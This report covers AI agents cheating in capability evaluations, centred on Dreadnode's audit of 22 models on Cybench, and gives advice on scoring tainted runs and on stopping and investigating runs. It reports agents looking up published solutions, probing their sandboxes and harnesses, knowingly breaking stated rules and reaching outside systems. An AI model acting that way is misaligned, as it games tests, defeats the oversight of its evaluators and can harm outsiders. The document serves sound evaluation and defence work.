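CAISI suggests letting a model judge automatically fail offending runs when rule-breaking is common. This saves staff time, but a judge with GPT-5.4's error rate would fail about one in six legitimate passes. Evaluators who want automatic failures should first measure the rate of false flags on their own tasks, and have a person check any failure that could change a published comparison.

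### Dreadnode's audit of 22 models

In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the AI security company Dreadnode measured how much review can change a benchmark's scores. It ran 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. Each agent had web search and up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

Every model attempted every task under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution online. The severe prompt listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

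The audit had four stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and classified the agent's actions.
2. A program searched for suspicious patterns, such as the name of a hacking competition in a web search.
3. The model judge reconsidered actions that only the program had flagged.
4. A person resolved the remaining disagreements and spot-checked the less certain verdicts.

The researchers added the program because the judge tended to overlook cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They left out one model's runs under the standard prompt, most of which ended almost immediately, and analysed the remaining 1,495 runs.

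The audit was thorough, but a model judge did most of the reading, and the researchers did not separately measure its accuracy beforehand. The judge was also one of the 22 models under test, and it had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. Nothing indicates that it favoured itself, but using a judge from outside the test would have removed that possibility.

#### The baseline scores

Under the baseline prompt, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, a *pass rate* of 41.5%. The audit found cheating in 78 of those passes, or 37.1%. That left 132 clean passes out of 506 attempts, a *solve rate* of 26.1%.

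Agents tried to cheat in 33.0% of all runs, passing or failing. The only model that never tried, DeepSeek-R1-0528, passed no baseline tasks.

The table shows clean passes out of all passes for four of the models. Each attempted 23 tasks per prompt.

| Model | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 19 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 19 | 17 of 17 | 16 of 16 |
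| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 17 | 17 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 7 of 8 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had 19 passes at baseline, but only eight of Opus 4.8's were clean, and GPT-5.5 had almost twice as many. Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks cleanly when told not to cheat. The baseline solve rate counts only what a model solved without cheating, which can be well below what it could solve.

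Cheating also may not be the reason a run passed, because the audit counted any search for a published solution as cheating, even one that returned nothing. Still, 40 of the 78 passes that involved cheating came from five tasks that no model solved without cheating at baseline. An evaluator could start by repairing or replacing those five tasks.

### Instructions not to cheat

The warnings worked well, considering that they took almost no effort. The standard column below covers 21 models, and a run can appear in both of the last two rows.

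| Measure | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with cheating by web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs with probing of the agent's own sandbox or the harness | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The solve rate rose, probably because agents that would have looked up the answer had to attempt the task, and some succeeded. But eight models still passed at least once by cheating under the severe prompt. The warnings reduced web searches much more than probing, and seven models that had not probed at baseline did so under the severe prompt.

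Some agents broke the rule knowingly. In seven runs under the severe prompt, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then cheated. Qwen 3.6 Plus decided not to read a published solution but fetched it about 80 messages later, after its own attempts kept failing.

It is uncertain whether the warnings ever backfired. In Dreadnode's blog post on the study, also titled *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reported that the warnings increased cheating in four models. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from one cheated pass to two under the standard prompt, and Qwen3 Coder Next went from none to two under the severe prompt. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest increase, from attempted cheating on 7 tasks at baseline to 16 under the standard prompt, though it made no attempts under the severe prompt.

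The paper attributes these increases to chance. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, and even when no cheating occurred, the outcome changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise against treating a difference of four tasks or fewer as meaningful. Gemini's increase was larger, but it coincided with unusually long sessions and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

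The wording of a warning seems to matter. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a research task. Clearer instructions did not help, but adding one line that threatened disqualification reduced cheating to three runs in ten. Threats can also redirect an agent's effort, as when ExploitGym's rules led agents to look for the grader.

CAISI recommends stating only rules that the evaluator will enforce. Its earlier prompt for CVE-Bench banned looking up more information about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. In the new prompt, CAISI allows downloading the source code, bans using published analyses and exploits, and tells the agent that crashing the server by other means will count as failure. Clearer rules also reduced false flags from CAISI's model reviewers, so they are worth writing even if some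 agents ignore them.

### Why reported cheating rates differ

Hamin and Edelman's CAISI study found successful cheating in 0.3% of all Cybench runs. Dreadnode's headline figure is 37.1%, but that is a share of passes only. Its 78 cheated passes make up 15.4% of all baseline runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* supplies a further figure, AISI's rate for GPT-5.4.

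| Review | Tasks | What counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cybench, with internet access | A pass due to cheating | At least 0.3% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | 23 Cybench tasks, with web search tools | A pass with any cheating | 15.4% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | The same | Any attempt | 33.0% |
| AISI, GPT-5.4 only | AISI's cyber tasks, with stated rules | Any attempt | 14.1% |
| Thaman | Data and programming tasks, no network | Any exploit the rules detected | 0–13.9%, depending on the model |

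Part of the gap comes from what counts as cheating. CAISI left out failed attempts, which it found were much more common than successful ones. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating as a departure from what the evaluator meant to measure, whether or not the prompt forbade it. Dreadnode's baseline depends on a similar definition, because its prompt did not prohibit web searches.

The models and tools also differed. CAISI reviewed old transcripts, while Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them dedicated search tools. Web search featured in 161 of Dreadnode's 167 baseline runs with attempted cheating, while only 15 runs, or 3.0%, involved probing. That rate is within the range Thaman found without a network, though Dreadnode's agents might have probed more without search.

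Prompts can change how often a single model tries to cheat. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 56.5% of Dreadnode's baseline runs, 30.4% of runs under the standard prompt and 8.7% under the severe one. AISI's rate of 14.1% falls between the last two, which seems plausible for tasks with explicit rules.

Exploit rates also tend to be higher on harder tasks. Thaman tested harder versions of the same tasks, which took a median of 23 tool calls to solve honestly instead of 12 and offered the same opportunities to cheat. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, respectively. Those two increases involve too few cases to be individually significant, but no model's rate fell. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a larger contrast from METR, which found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and over 30% on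 research engineering tasks.

Results also vary with which transcripts reviewers read and how closely they read them. Kouremetis and colleagues mention an audit of 464 successful Cybench runs that found cheating in 16 (3.4%), but an audit of only successful runs cannot find cheating attempts in unsuccessful ones. CAISI and AISI both warn that their model reviewers may have missed cases.

A cheating rate from one study is weak evidence of the rate another evaluator should expect. Comparisons between models or prompts within a study are more reliable. Anyone who publishes a rate should state what counted as cheating, which runs were reviewed and how, and what the prompt and tools allowed.

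### What to do with a tainted score

Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks. Model A passes 60 but cheats on 20 of those. Model B passes 50 but cheats on two. Neither cheats in a run it fails. In a rerun after the evaluator closes the loopholes, A honestly passes 12 of the 20 tasks it had cheated on, and B passes one of its two.

| Treatment of tainted runs | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
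|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 60% | 50% | A |
| Count as failures | 40% | 48% | B |
| Discard | 40 of 80, or 50% | 48 of 98, or 49% | A, barely |
| Repair and rerun | 52% | 49% | A, narrowly |
| Report both pass rate and solve rate | 60% and 40% | 50% and 48% | Depends on the measure |

Counting tainted runs as failures means an agent gains nothing by cheating, and it requires no further runs. But it can understate a model's ability, as it did for Opus 4.8.

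Discarding runs in which the agent cheated avoids assuming that it would have failed otherwise. However, agents often cheat on tasks they find hard, so the remaining tasks may be easier than the full set. An agent could improve its score by cheating whenever it expected to fail. An evaluator who discards runs should therefore discard failed attempts at cheating as well as successful ones, and report how many runs remain.

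A rerun gives the best estimate of ability but takes the most resources. The repair changes the task, so the fairest comparison comes from rerunning the repaired tasks for every model, including those that did not cheat. Reporting both rates takes little effort and shows readers how much the results depend on the choice. In the example, the ranges overlap, so the evaluator should not name a winner without a rerun.

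METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

| Treatment | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
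| Count cheating as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard cheating attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count cheating as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating such a capable model's abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead judged from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

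CAISI suggests discarding tainted runs when they are rare and automatically scoring them as failures when they are common. AISI manually reviews transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results. It warns that the reviews take time, which faster model releases may not allow.

Model developers do less, at least for hacking tests. Kouremetis and colleagues found that four of the seven providers in their study had published reports of cyber evaluations, but none of the four reported auditing the results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores, but its report did not mention a similar check on the model's cyber scores.

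Evaluators should settle the grader and their rule for tainted runs before the evaluation starts. For most purposes, the solve rate is a sensible main figure, with the pass rate beside it and reruns wherever the difference between the two would change a decision. Safety evaluators should be more careful about counting cheating as failure, because this could make a dangerous model look less capable than it is.

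### Stopping a run

Review after the fact can correct a score, but it cannot prevent harm to outsiders. For that, someone has to watch the run and be able to stop it. The incidents of 2026 suggest stopping rules like these:

| Sign | First response |
|---|---|
| Traffic to a destination the task does not need, or through a service that hides its origin | Cut the network connection and pause the run |
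| Use of credentials that the operator did not issue | Pause the run and have the owner replace the credentials |
| Contact with real people, or changes to an outside service | Stop every run of the evaluation |
| Notes or files from another run | Pause all runs that share the service |
| Interference with the grader, the host or the records | Pause the run and secure the outside records |
| A search for published answers | Let the run finish and mark it for review |

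The last sign may mean the score is invalid, but it usually poses no risk to anyone outside the test. Stopping a run for every such search would have ended about a third of Dreadnode's baseline runs.

An automatic monitor can react faster than a person, but with false-flag rates like those Mohl and colleagues measured, it would often interrupt honest work. Pausing the run is a good compromise because a person can resume it if the alarm was false. The harness should also stop the task's clock during the pause so that a false alarm doesn't use up the agent's time.

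The person on duty should have the authority to stop a run, or the whole evaluation, without asking anyone. OpenAI's staff had an alert and the right explanation on 27 June but let ExploitGym continue. Waiting can give an agent hours on someone else's systems, which is worse than losing some computing time to an unnecessary stop. Restarting should require approval from someone outside the evaluation team, who can confirm that the cause is fixed.

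After its alert went off in July, AISI quickly ended the runs and cut off internal access to its most capable models, which kept other staff from starting similar runs during the investigation.

### After the stop

Many harnesses delete a sandbox as soon as its run ends, so the stop procedure should override that deletion to keep the evidence intact for investigators. Staff can disconnect the machine, copy its memory and disk, and secure the proxy, host and model connection logs before anyone cleans up. They should also copy whatever the agent posted on outside services before asking for it to be removed.

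Outsiders who may be affected need a warning before the investigation is complete, because they may still be able to limit the damage. A useful warning identifies the evaluator as the source and lists the times, accounts, addresses and credentials involved. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub what the agents had done. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR.

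The evaluator then needs to check whether the same thing happened before. AISI combined automated searches with expert reading to review all 122 runs, and then began auditing its past evaluations. To find false scores, an evaluator can search old transcripts for the same behavior and run the repaired grader on saved submissions. If the necessary files no longer exist, the evaluator should mark the old score as unverified.

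Transcripts from other organisations can help too. CAISI learned from published transcripts that others had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether agents should have internet access, so CAISI had no warning that the scores might not be comparable.

A correction should give the old and new scores, the cause of the error, the number of affected runs and the rule used to rescore them. It should also state which runs the reviewers could not check. The evaluator should send the correction directly to anyone known to have relied on the old score, such as a developer deciding whether to release the model, because they may not see a notice on a website.
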